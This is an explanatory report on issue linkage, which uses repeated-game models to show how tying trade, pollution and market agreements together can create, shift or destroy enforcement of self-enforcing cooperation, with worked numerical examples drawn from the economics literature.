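# Issue linkage: using cooperation in one area to enforce agreements in another

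## What issue linkage is and why agreements without an enforcer need it

Issue linkage means making conduct or concessions in one area depend on conduct in another. Economists and political scientists use the term mostly for dealings between governments, which sign treaties on trade, pollution, arms and much else without a court that can force them to comply. *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from ordinary life, in which two coworkers are also neighbours. How loudly one of them plays music at home may influence how well the two work together the next day.

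Suppose two countries share a lake. Their trade agreement holds without much trouble because both earn from it every month. Their agreement to limit factory pollution in the lake is poorly kept because each government pays the full cost of its own filters but gets only part of the benefit. So they link the two agreements. A country that breaks the pollution limits now also loses the low tariffs on its exports, and a minister tempted to let the filters lapse has to consider the lost exports too. This is enforcement linkage, in which a breach in one area is punished in another.

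Most international agreements cover one issue each, although most of the theory favours linkage, according to *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's dissertation that summarises a 2016 survey by the economist Giovanni Maggi. This report examines whether linking issues adds cooperation, only moves it from one issue to another, or turns one dispute into two. It draws on laboratory and industry evidence, on trade, environmental and arms agreements, and on proposals to trade access to chips and markets for restraint in AI.

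### Keeping a promise that nobody can enforce

A country will leave a treaty once it sees more gain in leaving than in staying. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2023) call this the sovereignty constraint in *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements*. An agreement that survives under this constraint is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because doing so is in its interest.

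The standard model of such an agreement is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two countries each choose to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (cheat). If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If only one cheats, the cheater gets the temptation payoff T and the other gets the sucker's payoff S. If both cheat, each gets the punishment payoff P. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. In a single round, cheating is better whatever the other country does, since T > R and P > S. Both therefore cheat and get P, though both would have preferred R. The model usually also assumes that 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at cheating.

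Repetition changes this if the future matters enough. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period matters relative to the present one. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period. Montez and colleagues, who ran the game in a laboratory, set δ as the probability that play continues. A government that expects to lose office soon may act on a low δ regardless of its country's long-run interests.

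The simplest way to use the future as a threat is a trigger strategy, in which each side cooperates until someone cheats and then stops. In the harshest version, the "grim" trigger, cooperation never resumes, which is why it sustains cooperation at the lowest δ. Within the model, carrying out the threat is also in each side's interest, because once each expects the other to defect, cooperating alone would yield S instead of the better P.

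Now compare the two courses open to a country. If it cooperates for ever it gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. If it cheats it gets T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if the first is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The same condition in another form is easier to read:

T − R ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (R − P).

This condition is the incentive constraint. Its left side is the gain from cheating now, and its right side is the later loss from punishment, which is R − P in every future period, discounted to today. If the right side is larger, the difference is the slack, meaning the punishment is heavier than needed to deter cheating.

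Some invented numbers for the two countries on the lake:

| Agreement | T | R | P | S | Lowest δ at which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1/4 |
| Pollution | 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 3/5 |

Let δ be 1/2 for both governments, so that all future periods together weigh as much as the present one. A government that cheats on trade gains 4 − 3 = 1 now and loses 3 later, so the trade agreement holds with a slack of 2. A government that cheats on pollution gains 5 − 2 = 3 now and loses only 2 later, so the pollution agreement falls short by 1 and both sides cheat at once. A linked threat would use the slack on trade to cover the shortfall on pollution.

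The formula also shows what makes a promise harder to keep. A larger T or P raises the threshold, and a larger R lowers it. If life without the pollution agreement improved so that P rose from 0 to 1, the threshold would rise from 3/5 to 3/4, because a country would lose less if the deal collapsed. (Montez and colleagues write that a higher P lowers the threshold, but their own formula gives the opposite.) The sucker's payoff S doesn't affect the threshold, since a country deciding whether to cheat compares only R, T and P.

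The model assumes that each side immediately sees what the other did and knows the payoffs. Political scientist James Fearon makes a more basic criticism in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He points out that scholars who apply such games to real cases have little guidance on how to rank a government's preferences, or on what "cooperate" and "defect" mean in a given dispute, and that these choices largely determine the results. The numbers in the table have the same problem. They illustrate the direction of effects but are not estimates.

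### Three kinds of linkage

*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) reviews the theoretical work on issue linkage using Maggi's division of it into three kinds.

In negotiation linkage, governments bargain over several issues together, so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. A large example is the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiation that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its participants decided at the outset that each would have to accept most of the agreements as a single package, which tied rules on intellectual property and investment to tariff cuts. Theorists study this kind of linkage with bargaining games.

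Enforcement linkage applies after an agreement is signed. For example, the European Union grants developing countries lower tariffs than it owes them under general trade rules, and it can penalise a country's exports by withdrawing those preferences if the country violates the international conventions on forced labour. The natural tool for studying enforcement linkage is the repeated game. *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma to include punishment across issues and punishment by third parties. It also covers links between domestic and international bargains, where a defection at home may cause an international bargain to break down.

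In participation linkage, members of an agreement use measures in another area to penalise outsiders or reward those that join. It differs from enforcement linkage because the outsiders have broken no promise. The best-known proposal is William Nordhaus's climate club of 2015, whose members would cut emissions and put import duties on goods from countries that stay out. Trade is the usual tool because, according to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding than cooperation to supply a global public good such as a stable climate. Members can exclude a country from their markets, but they can't exclude it from the benefits of a stable climate.

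One treaty can contain more than one kind of linkage. The Uruguay Round package was negotiation linkage while governments bargained over it. The WTO's dispute rules then allowed, in limited circumstances, cross-retaliation, in which a government answers a breach in one sector by withdrawing concessions in another. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) examines whether trade rules are right to restrict this practice and how many issues a single agreement should regulate.

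### What a package deal solves and what it leaves open

The early economic work was about negotiation. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) observed that most of the publicised linkages of its day looked like attempts by strong countries to use their bargaining power in one area to get their way in others. Richard Nixon's handling of Japan fits that description fairly well. He tied the return of Okinawa, then under American occupation, to a textile pact that Japan did not want. Tollison and Willett argued that linkage could also rest on mutual interest, as ordinary exchange does.

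For example, two countries might negotiate over two issues, each with one unit of benefit to divide. Country A values a unit of the first issue at 2 and a unit of the second at 1, while Country B values them at 1 and 2. If they negotiate the issues separately and split each evenly, each country gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If they negotiate them together, A can take all of the first and B all of the second, and each gets 2. As with comparative advantage in trade, both gain because each gives way on the issue it cares less about. If the two countries had the same valuations, linking the issues would add nothing.

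In principle, governments could use cash instead of linkage to compensate a country that loses on one issue. Conconi notes that they rarely do, which is much of the reason for negotiating several issues together. But Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the pioneers of linkage stressed its added transaction costs, and by Vaaßen's account Tollison and Willett thought it unattractive once there were many parties or interests to satisfy. A country that would lose very heavily on an issue may also do better to keep it off the agenda, since refusing to discuss it is a believable commitment not to concede. The order of negotiations can matter too. Conconi describes a model by Brian Copeland in which countries that import pollution-intensive goods want to negotiate trade and the environment together, while countries that export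 them want to settle free trade first. Free trade commits the exporters to pollute more, which strengthens their bargaining position in later talks on pollution.

None of this gives either country a reason to keep the bargain. In the package that gives each country 2, once B has given way on the first issue, A can refuse to give way on the second and get a temptation payoff of 3 until B responds. The package must satisfy the same incentive constraint as any other agreement. If cheating leads to no deal at all, with a payoff of 0, the package holds for δ of at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. If the countries would instead fall back on their separate deals, worth 1.5 to each country, and those deals held, the threshold would be (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.5) = 2/3. A package can therefore be better for both sides than separate deals and still be harder to keep.

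Fearon's article distinguishes bargaining problems from enforcement problems. A bargaining problem exists when all parties prefer several possible agreements to none but rank those agreements differently. An enforcement problem exists when the parties have settled on one agreement but each may gain by reneging on it. Scholars of international relations had tended to ask which of the two problems a given issue resembled. Fearon argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves both, in sequence, because there are always many ways to write an arms or environmental treaty, and states have to choose one before they can enforce it. He criticised colleagues for using the repeated prisoner's dilemma to model bargaining, when it models only enforcement.

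Fearon also found that the bargaining and enforcement stages can conflict. A long shadow of the future (a high δ) makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also means both sides will live with the terms for a long time, so each has more reason to hold out for a better deal. This result comes from a formal model, which he checked only briefly against cases, mainly the early Cold War arms competition. If it is right, enforcement linkage may make agreements slower to reach because it makes them more durable.

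### Side payments and sanctions

A one-time payment can persuade a country to sign an agreement without giving it a reason to comply. If one country pays another 10 units when they sign the pollution agreement, the recipient keeps the 10 whether it later cooperates or cheats. A payment made every period can deter cheating if it stops after a breach. In the lake example, 1 unit per period would raise the recipient's loss from punishment from 2 to 3, just enough to match its gain from cheating. But the payer's loss from punishment was also 1 unit too small, and making the payments reduces it further. When both countries are tempted to cheat, payments between them strengthen one's incentive to comply but weaken the other's, whereas the threat of ending a trade agreement discourages both from cheating.

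Sanctions are harder to tell apart from enforcement linkage, because both can change the target's payoffs by the same amount. A penalty that lowers P by 1 unit in every period after a breach would also make the pollution agreement hold. The difference is whether both sides have accepted the obligations being enforced. In *Coercive trade policy*, Anesi and Facchini describe unilateral coercion as a demand backed by one-sided retaliation, free of any international obligation, and contrast it with coercion through an institution such as the WTO. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, for example, let the United States unilaterally penalise countries whose trade practices it judged unfair. The target of such a sanction need not have promised anything, and the country imposing it decides alone what counts as an offence. Under enforcement linkage, both sides have accepted the obligations in each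 area and know beforehand what they would lose by a breach. The penalty is the loss of cooperation that both value, so either side can use it against the other.

Some arrangements fall between unilateral pressure and linkage that enforces an agreement. The European Union can grant or withdraw tariff preferences for developing countries on its own authority, which looks like unilateral pressure. But to get the extra preferences for vulnerable countries, a government must first ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring of how it carries them out, so it has made a promise it could break. Still, only the EU can threaten retaliation, since the scheme doesn't let the poorer country answer a European breach in kind.

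## How spare enforcement in one agreement can support another

On the lake, the trade agreement has a slack of 2 and the pollution agreement falls short by 1, so one threat covering both looks strong enough. The standard proof that this works comes from the study of price-fixing. Two airlines that quietly keep fares high on a route are in much the same position as two governments with a treaty. No court will enforce their understanding, and each would earn more this month by undercutting the other. But airlines usually meet on many routes, and economists long suspected that this made them compete less aggressively. In the lecture notes *Flermarkedskontakt* (Norwegian for "multimarket contact"), Sørgard quotes a remark that Edwards made about conglomerates in 1955: "The multiplicity of their contact may blunt the edge of their competition". According to the notes, little theory before 1990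 could explain in detail why contact in many markets should matter. Bernheim and Whinston (1990) supplied the explanation in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*.

### One threat for two agreements

Suppose the same two parties play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same discount factor. If the threats are separate, each agreement has to satisfy its own incentive constraint, as trade and pollution did on the lake. Now suppose both parties adopt a grim trigger under which a breach of either agreement ends cooperation on both.

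A party that plans to cheat on the first issue will lose the second agreement as well. It therefore has no reason to keep the second agreement today, and it does better to cheat on both at once, collecting T₁ and T₂ together. Anyone who resists that temptation will also resist cheating on one issue alone, which brings a smaller gain and the same punishment. So only one constraint remains, the sum of the two separate ones (the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two issues):

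(T₁ − R₁) + (T₂ − R₂) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [(R₁ − P₁) + (R₂ − P₂)].

Pooling means adding the two constraints together. The sum can hold even if one constraint fails on its own, as long as the slack in the other is at least as large as the shortfall. In the lake example, a government that cheats on both agreements gains 1 + 3 = 4 now and loses 3 + 2 = 5 later, so both agreements hold with 1 to spare.

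Solving the summed constraint for δ gives the pooled threshold, which is the sum of the two (T − R) terms divided by the sum of the two (T − P) terms. It is a weighted average of the separate thresholds, with T − P as the weights. The lake's pooled threshold is 4/9, between 1/4 for trade and 3/5 for pollution.

Political scientists had a version of the idea before 1990. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, extended Axelrod's work on the evolution of cooperation to pairs of players who play several prisoner's dilemmas at once. He showed formally that strategies linking the games can make cooperation possible in a game where it would not be rational if that game were played alone.

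A more complicated pair of games shows more of what pooling does. The payoffs come from an experiment in *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work by Montez and colleagues. The payoff for mutual cooperation is the same in both games, as is the payoff for mutual defection, and only the temptation payoff differs.

| | R | P | T | Gain from cheating | Loss in each later period | Lowest δ |
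|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard game | 135 | 60 | 216 | 81 | 75 | 0.52 |
| Easy game | 135 | 60 | 144 | 9 | 75 | 0.11 |
| Both, linked | 270 | 120 | 360 | 90 | 150 | 0.375 |

With δ at 0.5, cooperating forever in either game is worth 135/0.5 = 270. Cheating in the hard game brings 216 at once and 60 in every later period, which is worth 216 + 60 = 276 today, so cooperation in that game alone falls short by 6. Cheating in the easy game is worth only 144 + 60 = 204, which leaves a slack of 66. If the players link the games, cooperating in both is worth 540 and cheating in both is worth 480, so cooperation holds in both. Each player then earns 135 + 135 = 270 a period, against 135 + 60 = 195 if the games stay separate and cooperation holds only in the easy one.

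### Where a link destroys cooperation

The same link does harm when players are less patient. If δ falls to 0.3, cooperating forever in one game is worth 135/0.7 = 192.9. Cheating is worth 169.7 in the easy game and 241.7 in the hard one, so the easy game has a slack of 23.1 and the hard game falls short by 48.9. The slack is too small to cover the shortfall, so in the linked games cheating is worth more than cooperating, 411.4 against 385.7.

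Players who expect a breach in either game to end cooperation in both will now cheat in both games in the first period, and each will get 120 a period. If they had kept the games separate, they would still have failed to cooperate in the hard game, but they would have cooperated in the easy one and each received 195 a period.

Montez and colleagues remark that a casual reader of the literature might miss this point. They knew of only one earlier paper that made it explicitly, and that paper assumed that players observe each other imperfectly. The assumption isn't necessary, because in the example everyone sees every move and nobody makes a mistake. Pooling adds up shortfalls as well as slack, so if the total is negative, neither agreement has enough enforcement while they are linked.

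With these payoffs the most cooperative result that each arrangement can support depends on δ as follows.

| Discount factor | Separate threats | One threat covering both games |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Neither game | Neither game |
| 0.11 to 0.375 | Easy game only | Neither game |
| 0.375 to 0.52 | Easy game only | Both games |
| Above 0.52 | Both games | Both games |

The link helps only in the third row. It is unnecessary above 0.52, at least in a model without errors, and harmful between 0.11 and 0.375, a wider range than the one in which it helps. The widths depend on the payoffs the experimenters chose, so they don't show how often real agreements fall in either range.

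The table also shows how a link changes the risk that governments run when circumstances change. Suppose a crisis pushes two governments' δ from 0.55 down to 0.3. Under separate threats they lose the hard agreement and keep the easy one. Under a linked threat they lose both. The link lets both agreements survive down to a δ of 0.375, which is lower than the hard agreement could survive on its own, but both fail below that point.

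### Agreements that come up at different times

Two agreements can have different thresholds even when the temptation is the same. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example in which two firms sell identical goods in two markets. If both charge the monopoly price, they split the profit, say 100, and get 50 each. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole 100 once, and then a price war leaves both with nothing. The threshold is (100 − 50)/(100 − 0) = 1/2.

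Suppose the firms meet every period in one market and every second period in the other. Retaliation takes longer to arrive in the slower market, so a firm is more tempted to cheat there. Profits from the next meeting in that market are discounted by δ² instead of δ, so the firms can sustain the high price there only if δ² is at least 1/2, which means δ must be at least about 0.707.

Thomas pools the two markets by adding the conditions δ ≥ 1/2 and δ² ≥ 1/2, which gives δ + δ² ≥ 1. This holds when δ is at least 0.618. When δ is between 0.618 and 0.707, the firms can keep prices high in the slower market only because they also meet in the faster one. Thomas calls the enforcement they use from the faster market "slack enforcement power".

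The figure of 0.618 is right only if the two markets are worth the same over time, because it comes from adding their conditions with equal weight. This requires the slower market to earn 1 + δ times as much per meeting, as it might if orders pile up between meetings. Sørgard instead assumes equal profit per meeting, which gives a threshold of 0.593. Under his assumption, at δ = 0.6, cheating in the faster market gains 50 and costs 75 later, a slack of 25. Cheating in the slower market gains 50 and costs 28.1, a shortfall of 21.9, so the two agreements just hold together. If the slower market earned 1.6 times as much per meeting, its shortfall would be 35 and the linked agreements would fail, because too little would be at stake in the faster market to support the slower one.

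The argument that a cheater cheats on everything at once assumes that players make both decisions at the same time. Montez and colleagues also studied a version in which players play the hard game first, see the result, and then play the easy game. Cheating in the hard game still gains 81, but the other player now retaliates in the easy game immediately, and the cheater loses 75 there. The net gain is 6, against a loss of 150 in every later period. A player who waits and cheats only in the easy game gains 9 and faces the same later loss, so this larger gain sets the threshold at 9/159. Laferrière and colleagues give it as 0.06 in the *Online Appendix to "Multigame Contact"*.

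That is lower than the 0.11 that the easy game needs by itself, and pooling cannot go below 0.11 when the games run simultaneously. If the same holds outside the model, linked agreements are easiest to keep when a breach of one is discovered before the other next requires a decision. A government that can hide a breach until it has cheated on both faces the same incentives as in the simultaneous game.

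### When there is nothing to pool

Suppose the two countries share a second lake with the same pollution problem as the first. At δ = 1/2, each pollution agreement falls short by 1, so linking them would leave a shortfall of 2. Bernheim and Whinston call the finding that linking identical agreements doesn't help the irrelevance result. Sørgard shows it for any number K of identical markets. Cheating in all of them multiplies both the gain and the later loss by K, so K drops out of the inequality.

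Linking also adds nothing when the payoffs in one game are a fixed positive multiple of the payoffs in the other, as Folmer and von Mouche (2007) prove in *Linking of Repeated Games*. Their theorem concerns the outcomes that very patient players can reach, but the threshold formula leads to the same conclusion at any δ. The two agreements have the same threshold, so the average of their thresholds is also the same, however large one of them is. If one agreement has ten times the value and ten times the temptation of the other, it has ten times the slack when both hold alone and ten times the shortfall when neither does, so it never has slack to cover the smaller one's shortfall.

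The irrelevance result requires that the issues have the same proportions, that the same parties with the same discount factor face each other on all of them, and that payoffs add up across issues. Papers on multimarket contact since 1990 have relaxed the last condition. For example, *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* finds that linking markets always helps firms collude when profit in one market affects how much they value profit in another. The result can also fail when signals are noisy.

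If the three conditions otherwise hold, the gain from linking issues comes from a difference between them, such as a smaller temptation or more frequent dealings on one, but a difference isn't always enough. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2021) studies two firms that meet in two markets and can choose among many degrees of collusion. In each market separately, they can raise prices until one firm is on the point of cheating. If the same firm reaches that point first in both markets, it has no slack in either, and its rival's slack doesn't help because each firm has to satisfy its own constraint. If a different firm reaches that point first in each market, each has slack where the other has none, and pooling lets prices rise further. Under some assumptions about the shape of the profit curves, the paper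 finds that a link has very little scope unless a different firm is the first to reach that point in each market.

This problem does not arise in the hard and easy games because cooperation in them is all or nothing. The players already cooperate fully in the easy game, so some enforcement is left over. A treaty that forbids or permits one act resembles those games. Where governments can keep deepening a tariff cut or tightening an emissions limit, they may already have used up the spare enforcement.

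### When each party cares about a different issue

So far both parties have faced the same payoffs. A link can do more when their interests are opposed. Suppose one country is upstream and the other is upwind. If the upstream country cleans its waste water, it loses 2 in every period and the downstream country gains 5. If the upwind country filters its smoke, it loses 2 and its neighbour gains 5.

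Neither agreement can survive by itself at any δ. The upstream country pays 2 for clean water that only its neighbour enjoys, so it gains from cheating and loses nothing later if the water agreement collapses. When the two agreements are linked, each country gets 5 − 2 = 3 in every period. A country that stops paying gains 2 now and loses 3 in every later period, so the linked agreements hold when δ is at least 2/5. Unlike trade in the lake example, neither agreement has spare enforcement to support the other. Instead, each country has a strong interest in one of the two issues and complies on the other to protect it.

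Carraro and Marchiori trace this use of linkage in environmental economics to two works. In *Interconnected games and international environmental problems*, Folmer, Mouche and Ragland (1993) proposed linked games as an alternative to paying countries to cooperate. In *Issue linkage in global environmental problems*, Cesar and de Zeeuw (1996) proposed linkage as a remedy for asymmetries between countries, where some gain from cooperation on one issue and others on another.

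Trading one-sided concessions can even beat full mutual restraint. In one pair of games from Folmer and von Mouche, mutual restraint on the first issue gives country A 2 and country B 1. If only B holds back, A gets 5 and B gets −1, for a larger total. The second issue has the same payoffs with the countries reversed. B would not accept −1 on the first issue alone, because it gets 0 with no agreement, and A would refuse the same terms on the second. If the issues are linked, B can hold back alone on the first and A on the second. Each then gets 5 − 1 = 4, compared with 3 from mutual restraint on both issues. This agreement is also easier to sustain. A country that withdraws its concession gains 1 once and then loses 4 in every later period, so δ need only be at least 1/5, whereas mutual restraint on either issue alone requires at least 3/5.

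Folmer and von Mouche prove that mirrored prisoner's dilemmas of this type always leave room for such a gain, but real disputes rarely mirror each other exactly. *The importance of structure in linking games* (Just and Netanyahu, 2000), written with Israeli-Palestinian water talks in mind, found that linking works when the issues have compensating asymmetries of similar size and that a strict gain is by no means automatic. When the two issues favour the parties in similar ways, linking adds only outcomes far from full cooperation, which matter mainly to parties that care how the benefits are shared. Kroeze-Gil's doctoral thesis, *International Environmental Problems, Issue Linkage and the European Union*, developed models for interests that are imperfectly reversed.

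Folmer and von Mouche cite the deal in which the European Union and Russia tied Russia's WTO membership to its participation in the Kyoto climate agreement. The deal shows that governments do exchange concessions on unrelated issues. But such an exchange resembles the case of the river and the smoke only if each side keeps supplying something it could withhold.

### Why players can ignore a link, and why they may not

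In theory, linking two issues can only add to the possible outcomes. The parties can always treat the issues separately, answering a breach of one agreement only within that agreement. Folmer and von Mouche prove more generally that any set of strategies that is stable in the separate games remains stable when the games are played together. At δ = 0.3, for example, the players in the hard and easy games could still cooperate in the easy one after the two were linked.

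They will do so only if each expects the other to treat the two agreements separately. Governments that have written a link into a treaty, or announced one, have told each other to expect the opposite. If δ = 0.3 and one government believes the other will apply the link, its best reply is to cheat on both agreements at once. To recover the easy agreement, both must drop the link, and each must know that the other has dropped it.

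When the pooled constraint holds, cooperation is possible but not necessarily likely. Eizenberg and colleagues stress that firms may keep competing even when their constraints would let them collude. This happens because each side is unsure what the other will do, which the incentive constraint leaves out. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate until the player cheats or to cheat from the start. The sucker's payoff, which a player gets by cooperating while the partner cheats, now matters, and it is 45 in both games. According to Laferrière and colleagues, cooperation is still the better choice for this player when δ is above 0.24 in the easy game, 0.56 in the hard game and 0.44 in the linked pair.

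At δ = 0.4 the linked constraint holds, since 0.4 exceeds 0.375. But for the doubtful player, cooperating in the linked games is worth 310 on average and cheating 320, so the player cheats on both. With the same doubts, the player would cooperate in the easy game alone, where cooperating is worth 155 and cheating 142. When Laferrière and colleagues had subjects play these games, many linked them, but cooperation did not rise overall.

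## When linkage creates enforcement and when it only moves it

Opponents of linking trade to environmental rules object that linkage helps the environment only by reducing free trade. If governments use the threat of trade penalties to enforce pollution limits, they have less of that threat left to keep tariffs down, so tariffs rise. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, calls this a reallocation of enforcement, in which linkage strengthens cooperation on one issue by weakening it on another. Linkage creates enforcement if it makes more cooperation possible on both issues, for example lower tariffs together with higher pollution taxes.

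The agreements in the earlier examples either held or failed as a whole. Governments that can choose how far to cut tariffs and how strictly to limit pollution can move enforcement from one issue to the other in varying amounts.

### How cleaner water can cost free trade

Suppose the two countries on the lake can choose among three tariff rates and two limits on what their factories discharge. δ is again 1/2, so the slack is the value of one period's cooperation minus the gain from cheating. The numbers are invented.

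| Agreement | Value of cooperation per period | Gain from cheating | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs of 10% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Tariffs of 5% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| No tariffs | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Discharges cut by 20% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Discharges cut by 40% | 6 | 7 | −1 |

When each agreement is enforced by its own threat, the governments take each as far as its constraint allows. They settle on tariffs of 5% and a 20% cut in discharges, and each country gets 7 + 3 = 10 a period. Neither agreement has slack, so pooling the constraints adds no enforcement. A 40% cut would need 1 more unit of enforcement, which the governments can get from the trade agreement only by weakening it. Raising tariffs to 10% makes cheating on trade less tempting and frees the 1 unit needed for the pollution agreement. Each country then gets 5 + 6 = 11, but people who buy imported goods pay more for them.

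Limão proves a general version of this result for two symmetric countries. Each imports one good and exports another, and each government can set a tariff and a tax on polluting production at any level. Without an agreement, tariffs are too high because a large importer can use them to push down the price that foreign sellers receive. Pollution taxes are too low because part of the harm falls on the other country. The two policies are independent if changing one does not affect what a government gains by changing the other, as is probably true of tariffs on cars and rules on whaling.

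If the policies are independent and both constraints bind, the summed constraint binds as well. Governments can then raise pollution taxes only by accepting higher tariffs, or lower tariffs only by accepting lower pollution taxes. They gain from such an exchange unless their separate agreements already struck the best balance. Cooperation weakens on the policy that is easier to enforce by itself.

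Even when two governments can only just sustain free trade, they would give up a little of it to support a higher pollution tax. A very small tariff does almost no harm to the two countries together, but it noticeably reduces what each could gain by breaking the trade agreement. This frees some enforcement for the pollution agreement, and the higher tax is worth much more to them than the last bit of free trade.

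Linkage can therefore increase cooperation on one issue without reducing it on the other only if governments have enforcement power left over after cooperating as much as they want on one of them. With enough left over, the linked governments could have both free trade and the best pollution tax. Limão assumes that they are too impatient for this, on the grounds that nobody observes full cooperation on either trade or the environment.

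He expects tariffs to give way, because members of a trade agreement can exclude free riders, which makes it easier to enforce than cuts in greenhouse gases. A pollution problem may also disappear as technology changes, for example if solar plants replace coal. Governments then expect an agreement on it to last for less time, which lowers their δ on that issue. If he is right, opponents of linkage in the WTO have a sound reason for concern, and an organisation whose main goal is freer trade has good reason to avoid retaliation across unrelated issues. But he does not measure whether tariffs are easier to enforce, and the result reverses if pollution taxes are easier.

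Linkage worked better in the case of the river and the smoke, where each country cleaned up for the other. Cesar and de Zeeuw had found such gains on both issues, but Limão points out that they occur only if neither agreement could survive alone. But governments can almost always sustain some cooperation on trade by itself.

### A test for new enforcement

Linkage can do more than move enforcement if the issues affect each other. Let G₁ and G₂ be what a government gains by cheating on issue 1 or issue 2 alone, and G₁₂ what it gains by cheating on both. Let L₁, L₂ and L₁₂ be what it loses in each later period when cooperation ends on issue 1, on issue 2 or on both. Limão, adapting an approach of Spagnolo's, shows that a link creates enforcement if

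G₁₂ ≤ G₁ + G₂ and L₁₂ ≥ L₁ + L₂,

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. Both must hold at the best agreements that the governments can reach with separate threats. Since each of those agreements already satisfies its own constraint, it follows that

G₁₂ ≤ G₁ + G₂ ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (L₁ + L₂) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × L₁₂.

One of the outer steps in the chain is strict, so the linked constraint has slack even if both separate constraints bind. The governments can use this slack to deepen one or both agreements. If the issues are independent, both inequalities in the test become equalities, and the chain reduces to the pooled constraint, with no new slack.

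The test is sufficient but not necessary. Linking two issues that fail one inequality may still create enforcement if they satisfy the other by a wide margin. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that both agreements will become stricter. If one issue is much harder to enforce, the governments may still prefer to weaken the agreement on the other to help enforce the harder one, but they can gain from the link without doing so.

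### Diminishing returns

Linkage creates enforcement if the parties value their total payoff with diminishing returns. Spagnolo (1999) proves this in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition* for firms that meet in several markets. Suppose two identical markets each have R = 0.5, T = 1 and P = 0. Each firm values a total payoff of x at √x, so going from 0 to 1 is worth more to it than going from 1 to 2.

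A firm that cooperates in both markets gets a total of 1 each period, which it values at 1. If the threats are separate and it cheats in one market, it gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 now, which it values at 1.225. In every later period it gets only 0.5, from the other market, which it values at 0.707. Cheating therefore gains it 0.225 once and loses it 0.293 in every later period, so it cooperates if δ is at least 0.225/(0.225 + 0.293), or about 0.43.

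If the threats are linked, it cheats in both markets and gets 2, which it values at 1.414, and then gets nothing in every later period. It gains 0.414 once and loses 1 a period, compared with 0.450 and 0.586 for two separate breaches, so the link satisfies both parts of the test. The threshold falls to 0.414/1.414, or about 0.29, mostly because the punishment is harsher.

The same two markets give different thresholds under other valuations of the total payoff.

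| Value of a total payoff x | Lowest δ for cooperation in both markets, separate threats | Lowest δ, linked threat |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √x | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| ln(1 + x) | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The first row is the irrelevance result of Bernheim and Whinston. The third row uses the logarithmic valuation with which Spagnolo illustrates what he calls scale economies in collusion. Under this valuation, firms with separate threats need a δ of at least 0.415 to cooperate in just one of the markets. If δ is 0.4, they cannot cooperate in either market by itself, but linking the markets allows them to cooperate in both. Since neither market has slack that could help enforce cooperation in the other, all the enforcement comes from the change in how much a firm minds its losses.

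Spagnolo also suggests viewing income from a second, unconnected market as insurance against punishment in the first. With the square-root valuation, a firm in only one market cooperates if δ is at least 0.29. If it adds an independent market of the same size, it needs a δ of at least 0.43, because punishment would no longer leave it with nothing. Linking the markets removes the insurance and brings the threshold back to 0.29.

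Firms may have diminishing returns because of factors such as caps on managers' bonuses, the rising cost of outside finance and managers' fear of dismissal after a bad year. Spagnolo cites many accounting studies in which managers spend resources to smooth reported profits, which they would have little reason to do if they cared only about the total over time. He expects the effect to weaken as financial markets improve. This evidence covers only managers, and his later work on treaties assumes similar preferences for governments without testing them. A government that can borrow easily after losing both its trade and its aid might have less to fear from a double punishment than the square-root example implies.

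### Tariffs and pollution taxes on the same goods

In Spagnolo's example, each market's payoff is separate, and the payoffs interact only through how the recipient values them. Tariffs and pollution rules often interact earlier, in determining the payoffs themselves. A tariff on cars raises the output of domestic car factories, so it changes both how much they pollute and how much a pollution tax on them achieves.

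Limão's argument that linkage creates enforcement rests on this connection. He calls a tariff and a pollution tax strategic complements if raising one increases the benefit of raising the other. A government that cheats on both agreements raises its tariff on imported cars and cuts its tax on pollution from car factories. The tariff leads the factories to make more cars and so more pollution. If each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the one before, the pollution tax becomes more useful, and cutting it becomes less attractive. The tax also brings in more revenue when output is larger. The government therefore gains less from cheating on both agreements together than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone.

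The punishment grows for a similar reason. When the other country retaliates with a higher tariff and a lower pollution tax, both measures expand its factories. The extra smoke that crosses the border does more harm than the two measures would do separately.

This works only if the pollution crosses the border. Otherwise the neighbour's policies affect a country only through prices. A higher pollution tax abroad would let the country export more, but a foreign tariff lowers the price it gets for those exports. The two foreign policies are therefore substitutes in their effect on trade, and the harm from pollution has to outweigh that effect for linkage to work.

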